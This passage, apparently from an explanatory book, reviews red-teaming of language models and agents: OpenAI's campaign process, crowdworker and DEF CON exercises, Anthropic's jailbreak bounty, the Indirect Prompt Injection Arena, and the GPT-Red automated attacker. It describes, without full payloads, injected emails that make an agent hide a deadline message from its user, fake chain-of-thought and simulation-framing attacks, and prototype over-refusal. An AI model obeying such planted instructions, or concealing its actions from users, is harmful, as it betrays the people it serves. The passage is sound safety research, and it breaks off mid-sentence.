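Some newer benchmarks still reject questions that current models can answer, but drop the cycle of retraining. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 very difficult academic questions in dozens of subjects. Its makers wanted to replace tests such as MMLU, a popular set of exam questions on which leading models had scored above 90%. They tried each proposed question on several of the best models available and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Reviewers then checked the remaining questions.

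Leading models scored low when the benchmark came out, but this was almost certain because the questions had been screened to keep ones those models got wrong. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how often they would fail on unscreened expert questions. Later models were not used in the screening, so some of their advantage over the original ones may come from making different mistakes. The benchmark is better suited to comparing those later models with one another.

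Screening also concentrates faulty questions. Suppose 2% of the submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly. The screening rejects those and keeps the other 20%, which come to 19.6% of all submissions. It keeps nearly all the faulty questions, because a model that gives the true answer appears to be wrong. The faulty share of the questions that pass is then

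2 / (19.6 + 2) ≈ 9%

If the models can answer 95% of the sound questions, the share of faulty questions rises to about 29%, even though the writers are no more careless than before. The reviewers have to find these faults, but each question is so specialised that few people can check it. After releasing the benchmark, its makers also asked the public to report errors.

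## How do people red-team language models and AI agents?

The workers who tried to fool BERT had one narrow task, and another person could usually check whether the model's answer was wrong. People ask chatbots about almost anything, and an agent can also act on what it reads. Organisers of a red-team exercise on such a system have to decide who should attack it, which version they should get and what counts as a failure. Ahmad and colleagues explain how OpenAI makes these decisions when it brings in outside testers. Their account is detailed enough to follow step by step, but they are describing their own employer's practice and give no figures for hours, costs or how many findings changed a release.

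### A campaign from start to finish

Suppose a company plans to release an assistant that can read a user's email and send replies. The red-teaming campaign starts with a list of areas to test. Company staff usually write the first version, because they have seen the early test results and know where the model has improved. Each area should come with questions for the testers to answer, such as whether a stranger's message can make the assistant forward private mail, or whether the assistant will help its user write a convincing scam. The outside testers then add questions that the staff missed.

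The list determines which testers the company needs. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI was more concerned with misleading pictures and biased depictions of people when it tested the image generator DALL-E 3. Scientists helped test how well its o1 models could plan biology experiments. Testers' languages and home countries can matter as much as their professions. Ahmad and colleagues expect recruitment to become harder as models improve, because fewer people will know enough to judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous.

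The company must then choose which version of the model to test. Versions without safety training are often harder to use and less helpful, so testers may underestimate what the model can do. A later version may refuse some requests but still lack the filters planned for the finished product. Only the released product has all the safeguards, including the monitoring that lets the company close an abuser's account. Before release, a tester might get the email assistant to write a fraudulent message and still not know whether the company would notice someone who asked for a hundred of them.

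Testers looking for unknown problems may get loose instructions, while those checking a particular safeguard may get a fixed threat model and a form to fill in. The interface also affects what they find. With an API, which lets a program send prompts directly to the model, testers can try hundreds of variations. In the ordinary product, they see what a user would see. OpenAI has also used a testing page that displays several replies to the same prompt side by side.

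For each finding, a tester usually records the prompt and reply, the type of problem, how serious it is and why. For the email assistant, the record also needs to include the messages it read, the tools it used and the order in which it used them, or nobody will be able to reproduce the failure.

Staff then compare the findings with the company's rules. Sometimes no rule applies, and the company has to write one or decide that the behaviour is acceptable. When GPT-4o imitated users' voices, for example, the obvious concern was fraud, but OpenAI also wanted the assistant to keep its preset voice, so it built a test that detects departures from that voice. OpenAI also used recordings from the testers, in many accents, to check whether the model performed equally well for different speakers.

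The last step is to turn findings into tests that the company can repeat easily. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI started with the testers' prompts in a few problem areas and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or sufficiently rewritten each forbidden request. Because GPT-4 both wrote the variations and checked the results, the test probably missed kinds of request that GPT-4 would not generate or would not classify as harmful.

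Other findings lead to new research. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could read and write Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. OpenAI then studied whether one model could compress a message so that another could recover it.

A red-teaming campaign also creates risks. A record of a working jailbreak is useful to criminals, so the company has to restrict who can read it. Early access to a model can also give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

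### From crowdworkers to DEF CON

An early large exercise used crowdworkers instead of selected experts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to make a chatbot say harmful things. Workers chose their own subjects. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated how well the attack had succeeded. They produced 38,961 attacks, most of which came from a small minority of workers.

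The researchers compared models of three sizes with four levels of protection. Models that had learned from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no clear trend. The version that was hardest to attack generated 16 replies and showed workers only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful, but it often resisted attacks by being evasive. Whether a reply is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, and people who reviewed the transcripts disagreed fairly often about which attacks had succeeded.

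At the DEF CON exercise in 2023, conference visitors could attack models from eight companies. In its transparency report, Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the event, counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and held about eight conversations on average. The exercise brought in many people who had never tested a model before, but they had little time to learn how a model reacts.

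The 2024 exercise was closer to the way security researchers report faults in software. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part in testing OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants reported behaviour that departed from the model's published description. A panel from the model's safety programme decided whether each report justified a change to the documentation, and paid a bounty if it did. This is a sensible way to deal with disagreements about harm, because the panel can compare the behaviour with a written claim, but it also makes faults harder to establish when a developer claims very little about its model.

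### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic set a much harder task when it offered a bounty for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole range of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the defence that participants tried to break. Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, and were trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

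In the first exercise, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten, but nobody succeeded. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical, which probably made it harder to break.

Anthropic then built a version that refused only slightly more harmless requests than the unprotected model, and ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. By its count, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on eight levels, each with a forbidden question. Four participants passed all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the winners a total of $55,000.

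Participants spent a similar number of hours on the two exercises, but the outcomes differed. The newer version may have been easier to break because it allowed more, or the public event may have attracted someone with a better idea. We can't separate these explanations because both the system and the participants changed. The prototype's clean record did not reliably predict how its successor would perform. Nor did it mean that the classifiers had stopped everything, since a participant in the first exercise could get several dangerous answers without finding a universal jailbreak.

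### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena focused on instructions that outsiders hide in material an agent reads, rather than on jailbreaks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

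The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as email or shopping services; in 15, it worked on computer code; and in 8, it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to look for urgent emails. The attacker uses a marketing email to try to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If this works, the user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the agent.

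In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final reply. A program checked for the action by looking at the tools the agent used. A language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and each score had to be above 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose that threshold from experience in earlier contests and did not test it on these data.

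Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack. They knew exactly which action they had to cause, but not the full list of the agent's tools. They also did not know which model they were attacking, because the models had false names that differed for each participant. Participants wrote the hidden text and saw the agent's response immediately. If the attack seemed to have worked, they could submit it for judging, and if not, they could change it and try again.

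After removing exact duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants. Participants submitted about a quarter of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The overall attack success rate was thus

8,648 / 271,588 ≈ 3.2% per attempt

Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5% of about 19,600. Participants still found at least one successful attack on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and on Gemini in all 37. These results exclude four pilot scenarios.

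Concealment explains part of the gap. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus, the second figure was only about 24%, so its 0.5% rate implies that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% figure is more relevant for an attacker who only wants to delete a file or steal a password and may not care whether the user finds out afterwards.

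Success rates also varied with the type of work. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.1% on agents that operated a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, looked more like the material in the models' safety training. If so, the coding rate was lower partly because the tasks were familiar, and it might not hold for unusual coding work.

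They go too far in calling their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to this sort of attack. They reason that a real attacker would seldom see the whole conversation. The participants knew more than most attackers would, and the organisers had asked for any extra filters around the models to be switched off. But the success rate averages over beginners and people who were just trying things out, and participants could not spread an attack over several turns of conversation. An expert with more time might well do better.

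Another reason for caution is that Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models did best. The false names make it unlikely that participants went easy on Claude, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each. However, the scenarios may have resembled attacks that Anthropic had trained against. Most models also ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, but three, including Gemini, used it, so the conditions were not quite equal.

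### Why attacks transfer in one direction

After the competition, the researchers retried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on the strongest models usually worked on weaker ones, but attacks on weak models rarely worked on the strongest. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other competition models. None of the 276 that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus, although they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models.

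Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack can get past strong safety training only if it exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that most models share this weakness. Attacks on a poorly defended model can succeed with simpler tricks, so they fail on other models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took part in the research, gives a similar explanation in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

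The scenarios may account for some of the difference. The attacks on Opus can only come from scenarios in which Opus failed, and these were probably easier for attackers whatever the model. For example, if two of ten scenarios were so easy that most attacks in them succeeded on most models, and Opus failed only in those two, the attacks on Opus would transfer well. Most of the attacks on Qwen, meanwhile, would come from the eight harder ones. The same pattern would appear even if the attacks on Opus were no cleverer than the rest. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would help to settle this.

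Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, although attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. Each attempt ran only once during the competition, so some of the recorded successes were lucky, and some attacks that failed would have worked on a second try.

Attacks collected from weak models rarely work on strong ones, so a developer who tests a strong model with them will see very few failures and may conclude that the model is safe. The developer needs people to attack the strong model itself. An attack that works on the strongest model will probably work on many others, which makes those few attacks especially valuable and risky to publish. The researchers gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes and gave each developer the attacks on its own models.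 They published only 95 attacks, all on Qwen, none of which worked on any closed model.

### A few people did most of the work

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts, the submissions and the successes. They averaged almost 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for the other 414 participants. If the same 50 people led in every category, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. Their advantage was mainly persistence, though they may also have spent more time on difficult models and scenarios, which would hide greater skill.

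The discovery of reusable attacks was even more concentrated among a few participants. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which presented the situation to the model as a simulation. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the next three groups also came from a single participant.

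Without that one participant, the competition might have missed its most widely applicable attack, and a small red team could easily lack such a person. The concentration also affects the success rates, because the researchers removed only exact copies. A participant who had found a good method could change a few words and score again, so a single discovery could add dozens of successes to a model's total. Each model's total rose fairly steadily throughout the competition, so participants had not run out of successful attacks, but the totals don't show how many of those attacks used a new method.

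### Later contests and the system cards of 2026

The Arena followed a larger contest held in March and April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, later analysed the results. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, close to the Arena's 3.2%, but the similarity is probably a coincidence because the models and tasks were different and the earlier contest did not require attackers to hide what the agent had done.

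Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a company that makes open models, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge with several leading AI developers. This appears to be the three-week public bounty that Reflection says it is co-sponsoring, in which people attack agents in the software that real products use. Using real software should make the results more realistic than those of the first Arena, which simulated part of the agents' surroundings. No results seem to be available yet.

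Newer models are harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Developers still differ widely. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates cover all 15 attempts together, so they are not comparable with the Arena's per-attempt rates.

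Some public challenges now end without a winner. The programmer Simon Willison described one in June 2026 in which all 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. If the attempts had been independent and equally good, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%, but neither condition is likely to hold. The 50 busiest participants in the Arena made about 40 times as many attempts as that whole challenge. Willison (2026) was impressed by the progress but still advised against using agents where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

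Developers usually report their human testing in a system card, a document that describes how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, has separate sections on external red-teaming and on a live bounty. Reflection's report on Beam, its first open model, is unusually clear about the effort involved. Testers from two outside firms, Handshake and Mercor, spent 1,000 and 500 hours respectively on 13 kinds of harm, from biological weapons to breaches of privacy. They worked throughout development, and Reflection used the failures found in earlier rounds to train later versions. Reflection's own staff made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours, guided by a list of 19 families of attack and helped in some areas by automated attackers.

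The report gives no success rate for any of this human testing, and without the findings a reader can't tell how much it achieved. The 1,500 hours average about 115 for each kind of harm, which may be plenty for copyright but rather little for biological weapons. Beam's weights are also public, so people can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and testers who only send it prompts don't test against that threat.

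Reflection gives more detail about a static test, in which it hid the same message in material that Beam read. The attack succeeded 3.1% of the time in one set of tasks and 3.6% in another. A short policy telling the agent to ignore such instructions reduced these rates to 0.3% and 0%. Reflection acknowledges that the test does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt their message to the model or the policy, which the public bounty should test.

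### How the exercises differ

The table compares an example of each format with the Marines' game in the traffic circle.

| Exercise | Who attacks | What they know | Feedback | Number of tries | What counts as a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic circle | Eight Marines | What they noticed in six days around the robot | Unknown, apart from the result | Apparently one approach each | Touching the robot undetected |
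| In-house team (Reflection, Beam) | Staff, with some automated help | The company's safety policy and 19 families of attack | The model's replies | More than 2,000 in total | A reply that breaks the policy |
| Outside experts (OpenAI) | Specialists in the areas under test | The instructions, and sometimes the existing safeguards | Replies, sometimes several side by side | No standard limit | Often no fixed win; testers report problems and rate their severity |
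| Crowdworkers (Ganguli and colleagues) | 324 paid workers | Little about the model | Two replies at every turn | 38,961 attacks in total | A harmful conversation, as rated by the worker |
| Public contest (the Arena) | 464 volunteers competing for prizes | The whole conversation and the target action, but not the model's name | The agent's response at once, and a verdict on request | About 585 each on average | A harmful action that the agent also conceals |
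| Paid bounty (Anthropic's prototype) | 183 active participants | The ten forbidden questions | The model's replies or refusals | Unlimited within about two months | One method that gets answers to all ten |

The Marines had by far the fewest tries and needed hardly any, which suggests that the robot was much easier to beat than a current language model. Their test also had the clearest definition of success, since nobody could dispute whether a Marine had touched the robot. Exercises on language models need rules to define success that clearly. Anthropic required all ten answers, and the Arena checked for one exact action, but each rule leaves out some real harm.

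Feedback is probably the most useful thing an organiser can give an attacker. In the Arena, people made about four attempts for every one they submitted, so they could learn from failures that no judge saw. Real attackers often get no reply to a poisoned email, but they may be able to buy access to the same model and practise on it in private, so it is reasonable to let testers practise too.

### What happens inside organisations

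A well-designed campaign can still achieve little if the organisation doesn't want to hear the results. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work at technology companies, universities and government projects. More than half had been doing it for less than a year. The interviews show what the work can look like from the inside, but the sample is small and the researchers found some participants through other participants, so the study can't show how common a problem is.

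One tester's team made a system generate entertaining false reports of a weather disaster. The managers first thought the reports might attract visitors on social media, but they later became furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. Van Riper made a similar complaint about Millennium Challenge 2002.

The way managers divided the work also limited testers. At a large social media platform, four people checked comments that an AI system wrote under users' posts. Each had a list of keywords to watch, and their discussions covered only those words. This was close to a manual static test. The four could hardly find a blind spot that involved none of the listed words, even if one of them suspected it.

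In several organisations, the same people attacked the system and proposed the repairs. One of them described a day that began with reading about new threats and ended with a report on what to fix. Combining the two roles probably speeds up repairs, because the person who understands the attack can explain it. But people who have just designed a defence have less reason to look for an attack that would embarrass them.

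Most testing took place shortly before release, when it was too late to change the basic design. Ren and colleagues also found that testers rarely used research on the people who would use the product. When asked whom they were protecting, testers gave vague answers that ranged from teenagers to people who easily believe false stories. One company did recruit especially aggressive users to join its professional testers. These users may well have tried things the professionals would not, but watching people who enjoy breaking a chatbot is a poor way to learn how it might harm someone who trusts it.

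Of 15 testers the researchers asked, 11 had high expectations of tools that would automate part of the job, but did not rely on the available ones, which they considered a poor match for their needs. The interviews predate the latest generation of automated attackers, so opinions may have changed.

### The strain on testers

To find out whether a model will produce abuse, threats or sexual material, a tester has to ask for it and read the result. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this work can harm testers psychologically and make them less productive, and that the danger is greater for people from marginalised groups. Companies often want those people as testers because they recognise insults and stereotypes that others miss, so they may spend their working days reading attacks on their own religion or community.

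Ren and colleagues argue that organisations give a disproportionate share of this work, particularly the moderation of harmful content, to people with little power, often without enough support. Only two of their 17 interviewees were women. One of them said that the mood in the room was uncomfortable when a male colleague presented pornographic material that the team had to assess, and much more normal when a woman presented it. A team with only one woman can't easily have a woman present such material, and if it does, she ends up with more of the worst material.

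There is little evidence on how often testers suffer lasting harm. In Ganguli and colleagues' exercise, most of the workers who answered a well-being survey said they enjoyed the task. They had received warnings and could choose their own subjects, so they could avoid whatever upset them most. An employee assigned a category such as child abuse or suicide has less choice and does the work for months. People who found the work distressing may also have left before the survey.

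Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and access to mental health support for red-teamers. Automated attackers could also spare people some routine reading, although somebody still has to check the worst outputs. At Reflection, for instance, safety staff manually reviewed the rule-breaking conversations that an automated attacker produced.

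## Do people find failures that automated attackers miss?

Three studies have compared people with automated attackers on language models, but they measured different things, and their main results seem to disagree. Researchers who attacked published defences in 2025 found that people succeeded in all 29 scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. On a website for practising attacks, users who automated their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while users who typed by hand solved 47.6%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. Only the study with 29 scenarios gives a rough count of the scenarios where people succeeded and the automated attacker failed.

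### A crowd against one automated search

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences work by adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, screening its inputs or outputs with a detector, or running a check that is meant to be secret from the attacker. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with old attacks or an automated attack that wasn't adapted to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defences, they achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12. On GPT-5 Mini, a standard attack from a public benchmark never worked, with or without a defence, but an automated search succeeded in 47% to 81% of test cases, depending on the defence.

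The search program has a language model write variations on earlier attempts and tries each one on the target. A second model scores the result from 1 to 10 by how close the attempt came to succeeding. The program keeps the best attempts, along with some that differ from them in length and style, and gives a selection back to the first model to improve. The program could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario, though most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

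The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants tried to plant instructions in material that an agent would read while it did office or travel tasks. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions and got a verdict on each submission, but they did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. The automated search had more information because it received any detector's confidence score.

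Participants also earned points only if the agent completed both the user's original task and the attacker's, while the search needed only the attacker's. But Nasr and colleagues dropped this stricter rule when they counted human successes for their main results, so the 100% success rate probably does not depend on it. Their detailed figures give puzzling success rates of 0.0% for GPT-5 on a travel task, with and without a detector. Either rounding hides a few successes or these rates follow the stricter rule.

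A bigger problem is that the 100% belongs to the whole crowd. A scenario counted as a success for people if any participant managed it, while the search had a single run. Suppose each participant has only a 2% chance of breaking a certain scenario, and 300 of them try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^300 ≈ 99.8%

so a crowd of mostly unsuccessful attackers can have a nearly perfect record. Repeated runs would help the search in the same way. If it had a 69% chance in every scenario and its runs were independent, three runs would break about 97% of them. Some scenarios are surely harder for it than others, which would make the real gain smaller, but Nasr and colleagues report large differences between runs and expect that repeating them would help considerably.

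The result is much closer when the search is compared with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. Individuals also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, so a lead of two scenarios is weak evidence that the best person was better than the search.

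The crowd broke about nine scenarios that the search failed to break in 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues looked briefly at the search's successful attacks and noticed no completely new strategy. The experiment is good evidence that a developer who relied on one run of a good automated search in 2025 would have missed attacks that a large group of people could find. It is much weaker evidence that a typical human expert was better than the search.

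### People with scripts and people without

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a website where the security company Dreadnode lets people practise attacks on AI systems. In many of the 30 challenges, the user has to extract a secret that the model has been instructed to protect. The 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts, mostly against models that were already old or small, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. About 2% of attempts worked, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on. The 69.5% and 47.6% figures use this second measure, which counts each user's whole record on a challenge as one success or failure.

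The "automated" attackers were people who wrote scripts, often from sample code on the site, not programs acting alone. The researchers inferred who they were from logged activity. They classed sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, as automated, and sessions with ten or fewer as manual. A statistical classifier and two language models helped sort the rest. If a user automated any session on a challenge, that user's whole record on the challenge counted as automated. This applied to 347 records, about 5% of the total.

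The comparison partly measures persistence, because the method uses request count to help decide which sessions were automated. Someone who made six half-hearted attempts and left was counted as manual, while a session counted as automated for its request count had to include many attempts. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. If every attempt had the same 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 8% of the time in 8 attempts and about 99% of the time in 472, even though the scripted attempts were no better than the manual ones. People who can write such a script may also know more about security.

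Another bias favors the manual group instead. As Mulla and colleagues point out, someone who can solve a challenge by hand in a few minutes has no reason to automate it, so many of the easiest wins were manual. That is probably a large part of why manual solvers were much faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Automated records still had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, so people's choice of challenges can't explain the whole gap in success rates, though on many challenges only a handful of users had automated anything.

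Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with promising ideas and use scripts to test variations on them. The advice is sensible, but their figures don't show that it works better. Users who only automated solved 76.9% of their challenges, while users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1%. Perhaps people switched methods when the first one failed, which would leave the mixed group with more hard challenges. To find out, the researchers would have had to assign users to methods at random.

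The records do show how much a large number of attempts can achieve. In one session, a user's script got the contents of a protected database table on its 614th request. Few people would have typed that many requests by hand. On another challenge, a person asked for the secret in the form of a game and got it on the twelfth try.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

Earlier automated attackers had trouble combining variety with success. They often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which dates from the period of GPT-4. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, to train an attacker against its Atlas browser agent, as OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes. GPT-Red is a much larger effort of the same kind. Wallace, Choquette-Choo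 and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain how they trained it. (Eric Wallace, the first author, also led the 20-round experiment on adversarial writing, and Milad Nasr, who led the study of the 12 defences, is another of the authors.)

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through self-play, like KataGo, except that one side attacks and the other defends. In each round, the training program gives the defender an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code. It also picks one place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and a goal for the attack, such as getting the defender to send private data to a stranger. GPT-Red usually receives the user's last message and the text it will replace. It drafts a replacement and tries it on the defender. It can then see what the defender did, sometimes including how likely the defender was to choose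 each word, and revise the draft as often as its budget allows.

When GPT-Red submits its final version, automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that a real outsider could not reach. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attack was designed to make it do. The defender must both resist the attack and complete the user's task to earn a reward, since otherwise it could succeed by refusing to do anything. Training then adjusts both models before the next round.

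In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths. In one test with nine defenders, attacks it had found for one often failed on the others, so it had learned to look for each opponent's particular weaknesses. The final run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models. OpenAI calls the run the largest documented safety training run.

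In one side experiment, the researchers tested how much adapting helps by giving a fixed attacker model the same targets and number of queries in two conditions. In one, it made separate attempts without learning from them. In the other, it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next, and it succeeded more often, particularly when it had many queries. Since only the feedback differed, it must have made most of the difference. The experiments with the Marines and the Go players also suggested that adapting helps, but they didn't hold these other factors constant.

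### Where the 84% and the 13% come from

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI privately rebuilt the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and used GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that people and GPT-Red "independently proposed attacks", and that people succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. The announcement does not say how many people took part, how many attempts they made or how much time they had.

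The human attacks in the paper seem to come from an existing dataset of scenarios rather than a new contest. Wallace and colleagues removed each human attack and had GPT-Red write a new one for the same place. If the 13% comes from running the existing attacks on GPT-5.1, some of the writers may have been attacking a different model, and none of them could revise an attack after seeing it fail in OpenAI's test. GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.1. The comparison would then be largely between fixed attacks and an adaptive attacker, which would have a large advantage whether it was a person or a program.

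The original contest supports this reading. People succeeded at least once in 35% of the scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest share for any model. They must therefore have succeeded against GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios it was tested on, although Dziemian and colleagues added it only for the second of the two main waves and it received the fewest attempts. OpenAI's 13% is far too low to be the share of scenarios that at least one contestant broke, unless OpenAI used different scenarios or judged the attacks more strictly. It is more likely an average over individual human attacks. Wallace and colleagues refer to an average attack success rate, while the announcement gives a share of scenarios.

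GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote one attack per scenario without testing it. It did considerably better when it could test its drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from practising on the target and part from its training.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept the arena's second condition, that in most scenarios the agent must hide the harmful action from the user. Leaving it out would make the task much easier. GPT-Red is for internal use only, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. Wallace and colleagues are more careful than the headlines and write in a footnote that GPT-Red is not "universally better than human red-teamers", who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

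GPT-Red is still a strong attacker, however well people would have done. It broke 84% of scenarios on a model that had already gone through a good deal of safety training. It also beat GPT-5.5 across ten tasks in which the attacker had to get a coding agent to leak data. Both did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 got stuck on the harder ones.

### Did GPT-Red discover a new kind of attack?

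OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a "novel class" of attack called fake chain-of-thought. Some models write out their reasoning step by step before they act. The attack imitates this style so that the model treats an outsider's instruction as part of its own reasoning. If the program found this attack before any person did, that would count against the view that new ideas for attacks come from people.

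But people were already using something very similar in the arena. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the human attacks into 27 strategies, and the one with the highest success rate (4.3% of 13,878 entries) was also called "Fake Chain of Thought". OpenAI dates that contest to the last quarter of 2025. Several OpenAI employees co-wrote the arena paper, and one of them, Xiangyu Qi, also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper.

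The two may differ in detail. OpenAI's claim covers *direct* prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user and tries to override the developer's instructions, while the arena tested indirect ones hidden in other material. A language model also sorted the arena entries, and its category includes any invented reasoning, however crude. Wallace and colleagues say only that the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and mention another research group that found it around the same time. They give no date, so an early version of GPT-Red could have found it before the contest began.

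Several people and at least one program probably arrived at the same basic idea separately. GPT-Red's versions worked much better, succeeding more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, compared with 4.3% for the arena entries across all models. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but a gap that wide suggests that GPT-Red is very good at refining an idea. In Go, by contrast, a program found the ring attack and Pelrine adapted it to other opponents.

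### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce attacks for adversarial training. Earlier versions contributed to several models before GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from the finished version. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also says that the model kept its ordinary abilities and did not become too quick to refuse.

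The 0.05% figure describes how the model does against the attacker that helped train it. KataGo's defended versions also did well against the adversaries they had trained with, but lost to new ones. To make some of their tests harder, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole sets of tasks out of training, including all those involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across these tests. Errors in the automatic scoring make 100% impossible in some of them, but in the worst case nearly half of the attacks apparently worked, far more than 0.05%.

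In the private copy of the arena, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. The old human attacks from the contest all failed. The automatic judge recorded one success, but a person who checked it found that the judge was wrong. The human attacks were a static test, so their failure is weak evidence of how the same people would do if they could attack GPT-5.6 directly.

A figure from outside OpenAI gives some idea of the difference. On the Gray Swan benchmark that Schneier cites, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance p of success, then

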